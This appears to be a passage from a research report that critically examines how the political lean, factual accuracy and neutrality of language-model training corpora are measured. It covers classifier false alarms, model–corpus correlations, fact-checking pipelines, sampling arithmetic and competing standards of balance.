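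The classifier probably does better on web text because most neutral web pages aren't about politics, whereas neutral news articles often are. When the team grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, large groups covered casual conversation, Python programming and cancer research, and only 658 documents fell into a group on government and elections.

So the news test doesn't show whether the classifier worked on Dolma 3. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) limits the correction to cases where the test data are representative of the material being measured. The range of possible answers is wide, as the next table shows. It assumes a sensitivity of 85%, close to the result on the Dolma test set, and varies the specificity.

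| Assumed specificity on web text | True political share of Dolma 3 | Political labels that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 82% |
| 98% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 7.0% | 2% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem with rarer material. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items don't break the rule.

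False alarms can also change the ratio of left to right. If specificity is 98%, false alarms make up 1.9 of the 6.0 percentage points. If they split evenly, the correct labels are 2.9% left and 1.2% right, and the ratio rises from 1.77 to about 2.4. If they are all labeled left, right-leaning documents are slightly more common than left-leaning ones. If they are all labeled right, the ratio is about 14 to 1.

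The classifier labelled only 2.3% of the DPO data political, so its false-alarm rate there can't be much above 2.3%. That is some reason to expect decent specificity. But the DPO data consists of chatbot answers, and the rate could be higher on web pages, which include sermons, campaign sites and angry comment threads. The best fix is for people to check a few hundred randomly chosen documents that the classifier labelled left and a few hundred that it labelled right, to see how many of each label were correct.

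Ceron and colleagues do acknowledge one bias in the other direction. The classifier misses more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, mostly by labeling them neutral, so the true left share may be higher than the table shows. Correcting for the recognition rates on the Dolma test set, and assuming no false positives, would put the ratio for Dolma 3 at about 1.9.

The labels also depend on the prompt, which defined left as a clear bias toward Democratic or progressive viewpoints and right as a clear bias toward Republican or conservative ones. Its examples of left-leaning vocabulary included "estate tax", which is the tax's legal name in the United States. A document's subject can also affect its label. Documents labeled left-leaning were often about minority rights or renewable energy, and those labeled right-leaning were often about Christianity, taxation or gun laws. Some of this difference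 reflects what each side chooses to write about, but a classifier that partly sorts by subject could label a dry explanation of gay marriage law left-leaning and a Bible study guide right-leaning.

### Counting by source

Web addresses also make it possible to check a corpus by publisher. Ceron and colleagues used the human labels on the news articles to classify the 94 outlets, then counted the documents from each. Left outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right outlets 0.20%. The shares were 1.34% and 0.22% in RefinedWeb, and 0.10% and 0.02% in Dolmino 3. The check doesn't cover the Pile or the post-training data, which have no web addresses.

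This is only weak evidence for the direction of the skew. An outlet counted as left if more of its articles were left than right, however many were neutral, and that rule put 74 of the 94 outlets on the left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% of the matched documents would have come from left outlets. The actual figures were 85% for Dolma 3, 86% for RefinedWeb and 80% for Dolmino 3, so most of the imbalance came from the list of outlets. Although the method is called "classifier-free estimation", it still depends partly on the classifier because, according to its description, it covers only documents that the classifier had labelled left or right.

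The two methods also give different sizes for the skew. For Dolma 3, the outlet ratio is about 5.5 and the document ratio is 1.77, so the methods show convergent validity only for its direction.

A different way of counting sources puts the two sides almost level, with the right slightly ahead, so even the direction of the lean is doubtful. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to study FineWeb, another corpus made from Common Crawl. It puts hyperpartisan right content at 24.8% of the 2025 release and hyperpartisan left content at 22.4%, up from 19.3% and 18.9% in 2020. These are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, since they are far too high for the web as a whole.

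Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suspect that the growth is related to which sites block AI crawlers, although they do not claim to have shown the cause. Among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0% of the neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. The left-right difference was smaller when sites were classified by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. By that measure, 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience blocked the crawler, compared with about 7% of sites with either a strongly Democratic or a strongly Republican audience.

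*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from the advocacy-minded organizations PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, goes further and describes the open web available for training as skewed toward conservative material. The underlying research covers 153 US outlets and finds that far-right sites are nearly 80% accessible to AI crawlers, while center-left sites are less than 40% accessible. But it measured permission to crawl, not the contents of any corpus. If one side publishes three times as much as the other, it can still supply most of the text after blocking half its pages.

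These counts can all be correct because they measure different things. One covers documents on any kind of website, another covers pages from 94 large outlets, and a third covers text from hyperpartisan publishers. "The political mix of the corpus" could mean any of these. None of them shows what the mix should be, which depends on how one defines balance.

### Comparing the corpus with the model

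To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues moved from overall political leaning to stances on eight policy issues. They counted support for expanded environmental protection, an expanded welfare state, a liberal society (civil rights and equality for minorities) and an open foreign policy as left. They counted support for a liberal economic policy (free markets and deregulation), a restrictive financial policy (spending cuts), restrictive migration, and law and order as right.

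GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the politically labelled documents and recorded whether each one supported or opposed each policy. The score of a corpus on an issue is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number of opposing ones. RefinedWeb, for example, has 839 documents in favor of environmental protection and 217 against, which gives 0.59. On restrictive migration it has 234 in favor and 280 against, or −0.09.

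The stance labels also contain errors. On the 200 test documents, 78% of the model's support and oppose labels were correct on average, ranging from 69% for law and order to 86% for migration. These rates are rough because only 26 to 68 of the documents took a side on each issue. People found the task hard too. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two annotators scored 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for financial policy.

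To measure the models' views, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as the claim that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated and an inverted one, combined these with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always supports a policy scores 1, one that always opposes it scores −1, and one that answers inconsistently scores near 0.

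The models' scores mostly showed support for the left-leaning policies, opposition to the right-leaning ones, and weak positions on law and order. Every corpus leaned in the same direction. The team then calculated the Pearson correlation $r$ between each model's eight scores and those of its data. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

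| Model | Compared with | $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, before post-training | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, before post-training | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
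| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, which Ceron and colleagues call very strong. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. The team attributes this to Pythia's many invalid answers, which is plausible because a model without post-training often continues a prompt instead of answering it. Still, Falcon 2 is the only model outside the Olmo family with a significant correlation.

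### Why a high correlation shows less than it seems to

Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, one per issue, no matter how many documents and answers each point summarizes. The intervals are wide as a result, and the rise from 0.91 before post-training to 0.96 after fine-tuning could easily be noise.

The wording of the issues raises the correlations. Support counts as left on four issues and as right on the other four, so any left-leaning corpus will score positive on the first group and negative on the second. So will any left-leaning model, whatever made it lean left. A model that supported all four left-leaning policies and opposed all four right-leaning ones equally strongly would have scores that correlate with RefinedWeb's at about 0.91, even though they wouldn't reflect which issues the corpus is most one-sided on. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb,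 reached 0.88.

A stricter test would word all eight policies so that supporting them is always the left-wing position. The correlation would then depend on whether the model leans furthest left on the same issues as its corpus. The imaginary model would fail this test because its eight scores would all be equal.

The corpora are also too alike to tell apart. Ceron and colleagues compared the four pretraining datasets with one another and found an average correlation of 0.96, with 0.997 between RefinedWeb and The Pile. They present this as a result about curation, which seems to leave the broad political direction of web text unchanged. But it also limits what the other correlations can mean. If a model correlates with corpus A at $r_1$, and corpus A correlates with corpus B at $r_2$, then the model's correlation with corpus B must lie in the range

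$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For Falcon 2 and The Pile, this range is about 0.84 to 0.91, so Falcon 2 matches a corpus it never trained on about as well as its own. For Olmo 3 and RefinedWeb, the range is about 0.76 to 0.99. A match of 0.9 between a model and its corpus would occur if the model had learned its views from that corpus, but also if it had learned them from almost any large collection of English web text, or if its developers had given it a general left lean in some other way.

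Ceron and colleagues concede much of this. They call the correlations "associative rather than causal" and do not claim that changing the data would change a model in proportion. They advise caution about the link between a clearer signal in the data and a closer match, because models without post-training answer inconsistently. They note that only Olmo 3 has data for every stage and that everything they measured was in English. They ask developers to document the political composition of training data, but explicitly do not argue for equal shares of left and right.

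The paper concludes from the small rise in correlation after post-training that the model's views already align with the data after pretraining. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. With eight issues and similar scores in every dataset, the correlation could be high before and after post-training for many different reasons. Changing the data and retraining the model could distinguish between them.

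### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked more questions and made a different comparison. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In one case, on whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

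Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents about each case, using two topic keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case on lethal injection, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept documents of fewer than about 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma, an earlier version of the Olmo corpus. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it), and they took the average rating as the corpus's position on the case.

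The researchers asked eight chatbots 30 times each for their own view of each decision, varying the wording and the order of the options. They then correlated each model's support across the 32 cases with that of each corpus, the public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices.

Two versions of the first Olmo model were the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus tested, Dolma. They correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63, and both results are highly significant. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with any group of people. Llama 3 70B was an exception, correlating at 0.48 with Democrats and at 0.53 with the corpus RedPajama.

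A gap such as 0.53 versus 0.48 may be due to chance. Both correlations use the same model's answers, so a test for independent correlations would be wrong. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the corpus and the respondents correlate with each other. For Llama 3 70B, the gap was not significant. GPT-4o and the two Olmo models matched three of the corpora significantly more closely than they matched the human groups.

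This is better evidence than the eight-issue comparison in some respects. It uses four times as many questions, and a general left lean can't easily explain the result, since a model that simply sided with the left should have matched the Democratic respondents. But the similarity between corpora is again a problem. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, another web corpus, correlate highly with one another, and all but two of the models correlated significantly with all three. The models that did so include GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. The study therefore supports the claim that chatbots resemble web text about court cases more than they resemble survey respondents, but gives much less support to the claim that each model resembles its own corpus.

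The comparison may also be circular, because Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested. If it rates ambiguous documents as closer to its own views than they are, and other chatbots share those views, models and corpora will appear to agree. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human annotator's on 60 documents, while two people's ratings correlated at 0.76 on 20 of them. The model's ratings are therefore reasonable, but they could still contain this bias.

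Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two post-training datasets and found no significant correlation, but the datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases. Keyword searches can also miss political material that a classifier would find in a random sample. The null result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.96 for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

### Political text in C4

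*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines C4, a web corpus behind several older Google models, on 15 topics. The researchers had a language model read each document in the role of several people with different politics, rather than asking it for one label. They then used equivalence tests, which can show that any slant is too small to matter. An ordinary test can't show this, because failing to find a slant might just mean that the sample is small.

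C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. The overall ratios in the other studies don't show how a corpus's political lean varies by topic.

The study also compared C4 with the answers of language models. According to *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the correlation across topics was 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B (statistically significant) and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B (not significant). These figures are second-hand, though the reported significance levels are consistent with a sample of 15. Both correlations are well below the average of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues reported. Differences in topics, models and scoring methods could each explain some of the gap, so no single number describes how closely models match their training data.

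The same summary shows how much a label can depend on the reader. The model rated an editorial about tax reform on a scale where negative numbers are left and positive numbers are right. It gave the editorial −0.2 when playing a left-wing opponent of tax increases and 0.6 when playing a right-wing supporter of them.

### What a left-right axis leaves out

A single axis works best when people's views come in two consistent packages, but many people's views don't. Someone may want both a larger welfare state and less immigration, and an essay that argues for both has no obvious place on the axis. Converting stances to leanings raises the same problem. In the scheme that Ceron and colleagues used, an open foreign policy includes support for trade and counts as left, while a liberal economic policy includes support for free markets and counts as right, so an article praising a free-trade agreement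 could count as both. The test set left out documents with mixed results like this, so the classifier's recognition rates don't measure how well it handles them.

The neutral label also covers very different texts. A recipe, a balanced account of a budget dispute and a manifesto for a centrist party can all receive it, though Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that centrism is itself an ideology. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), language models assigned more positive sentiment to politicians from left-libertarian parties and more negative sentiment to those from right-authoritarian ones, but centrist parties also tended to score well. That is a reason to keep the center as a separate category, since comparing only left and right would miss this result.

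The usual refinement is to add a second axis. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses an economic axis, which runs from state intervention to free markets, and a social axis, which runs from individual autonomy to collective authority, and allows a debate to involve only one of them. With these two axes, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language on the libertarian side of the social axis. Models differed a lot in how far they moved between languages. A comparison between an English corpus and English answers may therefore not hold when the same model answers in Spanish.

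Two axes can still be too few to describe political views. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses a questionnaire with four axes (economic, diplomatic, government and society). When the researchers told models to take on political positions, their answers moved far less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three.

Conflicts between countries fit the left-right axis especially badly. An article that takes one government's side in a border dispute may be neither left nor right, and a classifier with three labels would probably mark it neutral. Such material reaches the sources of training text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found state-adjacent propaganda in Common Crawl.

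There is also evidence that a model's corpus alone does not explain its views on this kind of question. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. The researchers described clashes between two countries, such as a warplane shot down over a border, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles so that the answer could not depend on who had attacked. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. Before post-training, it had shown no significant preference, even though the researchers describe it as trained mainly on Chinese-language text.

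In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. With so few families, this count is not statistically significant. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model without post-training might hold a preference that their multiple-choice format does not reveal. They did not measure the corpora, so they can't say whether the text about China was balanced. But Qwen's result is hard to explain if the model merely repeats the mix of opinions in its pretraining data.

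More axes would describe a corpus better, but they would make the measurement problems worse. Political text is only about 5% of a typical corpus, so each further division leaves fewer documents per category, and false alarms distort the results more. The categories also have to suit the place. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared models' answers in two languages on issues related to the United States and China, and called for measures of political bias specific to a language and context. An audit of a Chinese or Brazilian corpus would need its own list of political disputes and local readers to check the labels.

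## Can the accuracy and neutrality of documents be checked at scale?

A political label shows which side a document favors, but not whether its statements are true or whether it describes the other side fairly. Checking the statements requires comparing them with evidence from outside the document, while checking for fairness requires first deciding what a fair account would look like. Researchers use language models for most of this work, as they do for political labeling.

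### Splitting a document into claims

Most documents are right about some things and wrong about others, so a single true-or-false verdict is not very informative. *DecMetrics* (2025) summarizes the procedure that researchers usually follow to grade the accuracy of long texts. They developed this procedure for text written by language models, but it works on any text.

1. A language model splits the document into atomic claims, each of which makes one assertion.
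2. A search program looks for evidence about each claim, for example in Wikipedia or scientific abstracts.
3. A second model compares the claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, refuted or impossible to judge.
4. The document's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

The splitting step needs rules about what counts as a claim. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to skip advice and navigational text, and to keep only the factual core of a sentence that mixes fact with other material. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for the resulting list: each item contains at most one checkable assertion, the list covers the meaning of the whole sentence, it includes every person and thing in the sentence, and no two items have nearly the same meaning.

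The rules for splitting an article into claims affect its score. Suppose an article says, "The council passed the rent cap by six votes to five on 3 March, after a two-hour debate," and only the date is wrong. One model might split this into four claims (the cap passed, the vote was six to five, the date was 3 March, the debate lasted two hours), which gives a score of 75%. Another might split it into two claims, one covering the cap's passage, the vote and the date, and the other covering the debate, which gives a score of 50%.

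Errors can enter at every step. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) lists several: software can break a sentence at the wrong full stop, the tool that splits text into claims can miss a claim or invent one, and a model that rewrites claims to make sense on their own can add details that weren't in the text. The evidence is also incomplete. The study counts a claim as factual if a Wikipedia page supports it, so a true claim missing from the page counts against the document.

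The last step also needs care when scoring a whole corpus. If a report makes 100 claims, 98 of them true, and a social media post makes one false claim, the average of the two document scores is 49%, but 97% of the claims across both documents are true.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran the same set of checkers on claims from several fields. They included the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest, along with language models and much simpler programs. The best system on each of three datasets still made a lot of mistakes:

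| Claims | Possible labels | Best accuracy | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical claims written by experts | 3 | 70% | 30% |
| Climate claims from social media | 3 | 62% | 38% |
| Climate claims checked against Wikipedia | 4 | 45% | 55% |

A different system performed best each time. On the social media claims, it was a small model that was given no evidence. It had learned to predict the label from the claim's wording, which suggests that the dataset contains clues to the label that a real corpus would not.

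Much of the difficulty is in finding evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues gave the checkers the correct evidence instead of their search results, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The best search method found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results for the biomedical claims, but 12% for the social media claims, which use informal language and require searching 394,000 abstracts.

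Stronger checkers than these exist. The contest allowed only open models that fit on one graphics card and take at most a minute per claim, and the other language models in the test date from 2024. But better models can still misread evidence. Given the right Wikipedia page, the two checkers in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* agreed with human labels on 83% and 84% of claims in biographies. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for models that write from a source document they are given. Even the latest models from four leading developers added unsupported claims, with hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The leaderboard tests writing rather than checking, but both tasks depend on keeping to what a source says.

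A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a checker makes. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), language models judged true claims more accurately than false ones, perhaps because true claims are more common in their training data. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that models made more errors on claims presented as fact than on those presented as opinion, and did worse in underrepresented languages. An audit of a multilingual corpus could therefore rate documents in some languages as less accurate only because the checker performs worse in those languages.

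Most test sets also contain far more falsehood than ordinary text does. Professional fact-checkers focus on claims that look doubtful. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that they rated more than 75% of the claims in a collection of about 251,000 as false or misleading. That figure doesn't measure the share of false claims on the web, and a checker tuned on such claims has had little exposure to long stretches of correct text.

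### What studies have found in training data

No known study has checked a representative sample of claims from a whole pretraining corpus against outside evidence. The closest attempts use a language model to judge documents from memory.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) includes a check of 10,000 web documents chosen at random from a real pretraining dataset. A model labeled 66.7% as having no factual error, 1.8% as non-factual, and 31.4% as having no well-defined factuality, because they were mainly opinion or concerned private or obscure matters. Roughly two-thirds of the documents could therefore be checked, and the model labeled about 2.6% of those non-factual.

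Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *AutoData*. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, found at least one factual error in 28% of 4.48 million documents from ClimbMix, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and an average of 0.35 errors per document. They told the model to list only errors it was confident about, and to leave out statements that used to be true unless they are clearly wrong today.

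The 1.8% and 28% figures are compatible because the two studies measured different things. In one, a model judged each document as a whole, and a reader might reasonably call an article factual despite one wrong date. In the other, a model searched for individual mistakes. If every document in a corpus makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, then about 33% of the documents ($1 - 0.98^{20}$) will contain at least one error. Neither study reports how often people agreed with the model's labels on this data, so the true figure could be higher or lower than either estimate.

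A model that works from memory is especially bad at checking outdated text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, started from official corrections and so did not have to decide what is true. For example, the French version of one EU directive first told employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and a later correction changed this to two. Gracia searched a legal training dataset for 2,082 such errors and found 1,989 (95.5%) still uncorrected. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed something substantial, such as a figure, the meaning or the scope of a rule.

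The same study estimated that peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma corpus, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted. For 79% of them, nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction. A retracted paper isn't always false, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication. The percentages are shares of known errors, not of all claims, so they show that corpora rarely include corrections but don't measure how much of a corpus is wrong. One AI model did nearly all the reading, and Gracia had to revise the search rule for EU law after the first version failed its accuracy check.

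Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applies. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. A checker can therefore handle outdated text well if it has dated evidence, but many web corpora discard the dates.

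The remaining approach is to pick a few false claims and count the documents that support them. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims in three corpora. They searched for documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to label up to 100 documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.

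Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 31% supported a link between vaccines and autism, 61% between fluoride and cancer, and 13% between 5G networks and COVID. The estimated number of supporting documents ranged from 120 for one supposed link to 46,000 for vaccines and autism. These figures come from small, machine-labeled samples, but the method directly measures support for a specific falsehood, which an overall error rate can't do.

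### The arithmetic of a 2% error share

People could produce a better estimate than any of these studies, and the sample wouldn't have to be huge. Suppose that 2% of the checkable claims in a corpus are false. If people check $n$ randomly chosen claims without making mistakes, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side.

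| Claims checked | Expected false claims | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| 19,000 | 380 | 1.8% to 2.2% |

A very small sample is close to useless at this error rate, because a check of 40 claims has a 45% chance of finding no errors. Even when errors are common, a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate of the rate. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports errors in 11 of 40 machine-written training answers, or 27.5%, with an interval from 16% to 43%.

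The number of claims auditors need to check hardly depends on the size of the corpus. A random sample of 3,000 claims is as informative about a trillion claims as about a million. Auditors need a larger sample if they take several claims from each document, because a carelessly written document tends to contain several mistakes. If they take ten claims from each document and errors within a document have a correlation of 0.1, those ten claims are only about as informative as five independent ones. The auditors would then need about 5,700 claims to match the precision of 3,000 independent claims.

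Checking 3,000 claims at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, which a large developer could easily pay for. People also seem able to agree on such judgments. For *SMOL* (2025), a translation dataset, three raters checked each of 584 documents and cited their sources. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.82 and 0.87. Those documents were generated by language models, though, and obscure web pages may be harder to judge.

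Replacing the people with software ruins the estimate unless the software is extremely accurate on true claims. Suppose that a checker correctly recognizes 84% of false claims and 84% of true ones. In a corpus with a 2% error share, it would flag

$$0.02 \times 0.84 + 0.98 \times 0.16 \approx 17.4\%$$

of claims, and more than nine in ten of the flagged claims would be true. If the real error share rose to 3%, the flagged share would rise only to 18.0%. The prevalence correction used for political labels could in principle recover the right answer, but a mistake of one percentage point in the checker's assumed accuracy on true claims would shift the result by more than a point.

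Combining model labels with human labels is more promising. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses labels from three inexpensive models, adds human labels for some items, and lets the auditors stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. It needed 616 human labels on a set of news headlines to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the next-best method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation. If only 2% of items contained errors, the interval would need to be roughly ten times narrower to be useful.

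Some claims also have no accessible evidence, so more labor can't verify them. The model-written encyclopedia in *LLMPEDIA* (2026) starts from well-known subjects and moves on to more obscure ones. In an audit of 20,092 of its claims, the share confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56% along the way. The share shown to be false stayed under 2%, so by the end more than 42% of the claims were unverifiable. Web text about small towns, family histories or minor companies would presumably give similar results. Counting unverifiable claims as false would make a corpus look very inaccurate, while leaving them out would limit the report to the corpus's better-known subjects.

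### Detecting slanted wording

Research on neutrality grew rapidly when researchers began using Wikipedia, whose editors must write from a "neutral point of view" and often record when they change a sentence for breaking that rule. The edit history therefore provides pairs of sentences, each with a sentence an editor found slanted and its replacement.

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky used these edits in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013). They distinguished two kinds of slant. Framing bias comes from loaded or one-sided words, such as "seizure" for a rent cap. Epistemological bias comes from words that subtly affect how believable a statement seems. For example, "the landlord pointed out that repairs had stopped" implies that they had, while "the landlord claimed" implies doubt. Their program tried to find the one word in a slanted sentence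 that an editor had changed. Its first guess was right 34% of the time, and people given the same task were right only 37% of the time.

For *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020), Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues collected about 180,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia and trained models to rewrite slanted sentences as neutral ones. Wikipedia editors' decisions are convenient labels, but they reflect what volunteers object to in an encyclopedia. Film reviews and sermons break Wikipedia's rules, but this isn't a fault in them.

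People outside Wikipedia don't agree much more about slant. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2021), Spinde, Plank and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 3,700 sentences from news articles as biased or not. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.4, compared with more than 0.8 for the factual checks in *SMOL*. The best classifier had a macro-F1 score, which weights the two labels equally, of 0.80 out of 1. Even with a high score, the classifier can't be more valid than the labels it learns to reproduce.

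Results also vary by language. In CheckThat!, an annual contest for fact-checking tools, entrants' systems classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. In 2025, the top macro-F1 score was 0.81 in Italian, for which entrants had training data, and 0.51 in Greek, for which they had none. The Greek score is close to guessing, but systems reached about 0.8 in Romanian, also without training data.

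Subjectivity is only a rough substitute for slant. "I love the new park" is subjective but takes no side in any dispute. An article of objective sentences can still be slanted if it leaves out facts, such as the falling evictions in the rent-cap example. A detector that reads one sentence at a time can't find such an omission, because nothing in the sentence shows what is missing.

Language models can process the whole article and draw on some information about the dispute it covers, so they would seem better placed to detect omissions. But their verdicts depend on the instructions. One model placed the tax editorial on the left or the right depending on which reader it was told to play. Human checks of such verdicts are often small. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, used GPT-4o to sort chatbot answers into categories such as refusals, balanced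 answers and biased ones. Two people checked 15 answers from each group of questions, with an agreement rate of 75%.

It would also be hard to separate accuracy from neutrality by asking ordinary readers whether a corpus is "objective", even with a separate question for each. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people rate chatbot answers on approval, bias, fairness and two other qualities, and the ratings all moved together. They note that studies of news have found the same for accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity. Readers seem to form one general impression and use it to answer every question.

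### Three standards of balance

Even with better detectors, researchers would still have to choose what to compare a document or corpus with. The options are the same three as for the policy with 70% support: equal space for each side, shares that match public opinion, or shares that follow the weight of evidence.

The standards give very different results for a question that science has settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism (large studies have found that they do not), and for a dispute about values, such as whether the state should execute murderers.

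| Standard | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should the state execute murderers? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half of the text says that they do | Half of the text is for and half against |
| Public opinion | The share follows the polls, even if many people are mistaken | The share follows the polls, which differ by country and decade |
| Weight of evidence | Almost all of the text says that they don't | Evidence can address factual points, such as deterrence, but not whether execution is just |

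Jia and colleagues found that 31% of the Dolma documents that took a side supported a link between vaccines and autism. That share is too low by the equal-space standard and far too high by the evidence standard. Whether it is too high or too low by the public-opinion standard depends on which public is surveyed.

Giving opposing views equal space works badly for the vaccine question because it makes a weakly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one, a problem known as false balance or both-sidesism. Fisher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of presenting every viewpoint. They add that if the quality of available text differs between political sides, trying to balance them could mean adding misinformation.

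For the execution question, equal space is easier to defend, since no experiment can show which side has the right values. But someone still has to decide how many sides there are, and diversity scores have the same problem with their categories. Dividing space according to public opinion partly avoids that choice, but it gives a small minority almost no text, and it would have given early opponents of slavery very little.

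A weakness of the weight-of-evidence standard is that someone has to judge the evidence. This is easy for vaccines and autism, but on a question that researchers still dispute, a developer who removes the side with weaker evidence may remove the view that later turns out to be right. The standard also applies to the corpus as a whole, not to every document. If no document claimed a link between vaccines and autism, a model would have little from which to learn what the claim is or why people believe it.

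Many disputes mix questions of fact and value. Whether a rent cap reduces the number of flats for rent is a factual question, and whether lower rents for current tenants justify that reduction is a question of values. Weight of evidence would be a reasonable standard for the factual part, and equal space or public opinion for the rest, but people disagree about which part is which. Stray and colleagues quote a participant who rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin".

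### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, and they give several reasons from philosophy and political science.

- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too.
- Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- The idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.
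- Nobody can fully verify neutrality. The consequences of a choice are uncertain, and the intentions behind it are hidden.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought no policy could be neutral in effect, since any set of institutions will help some ways of life flourish while others fade. The same is true of a corpus. A developer can filter every page by the same rules and intend no advantage to anyone, but the rules may still remove more text from one side because its supporters write shorter posts.

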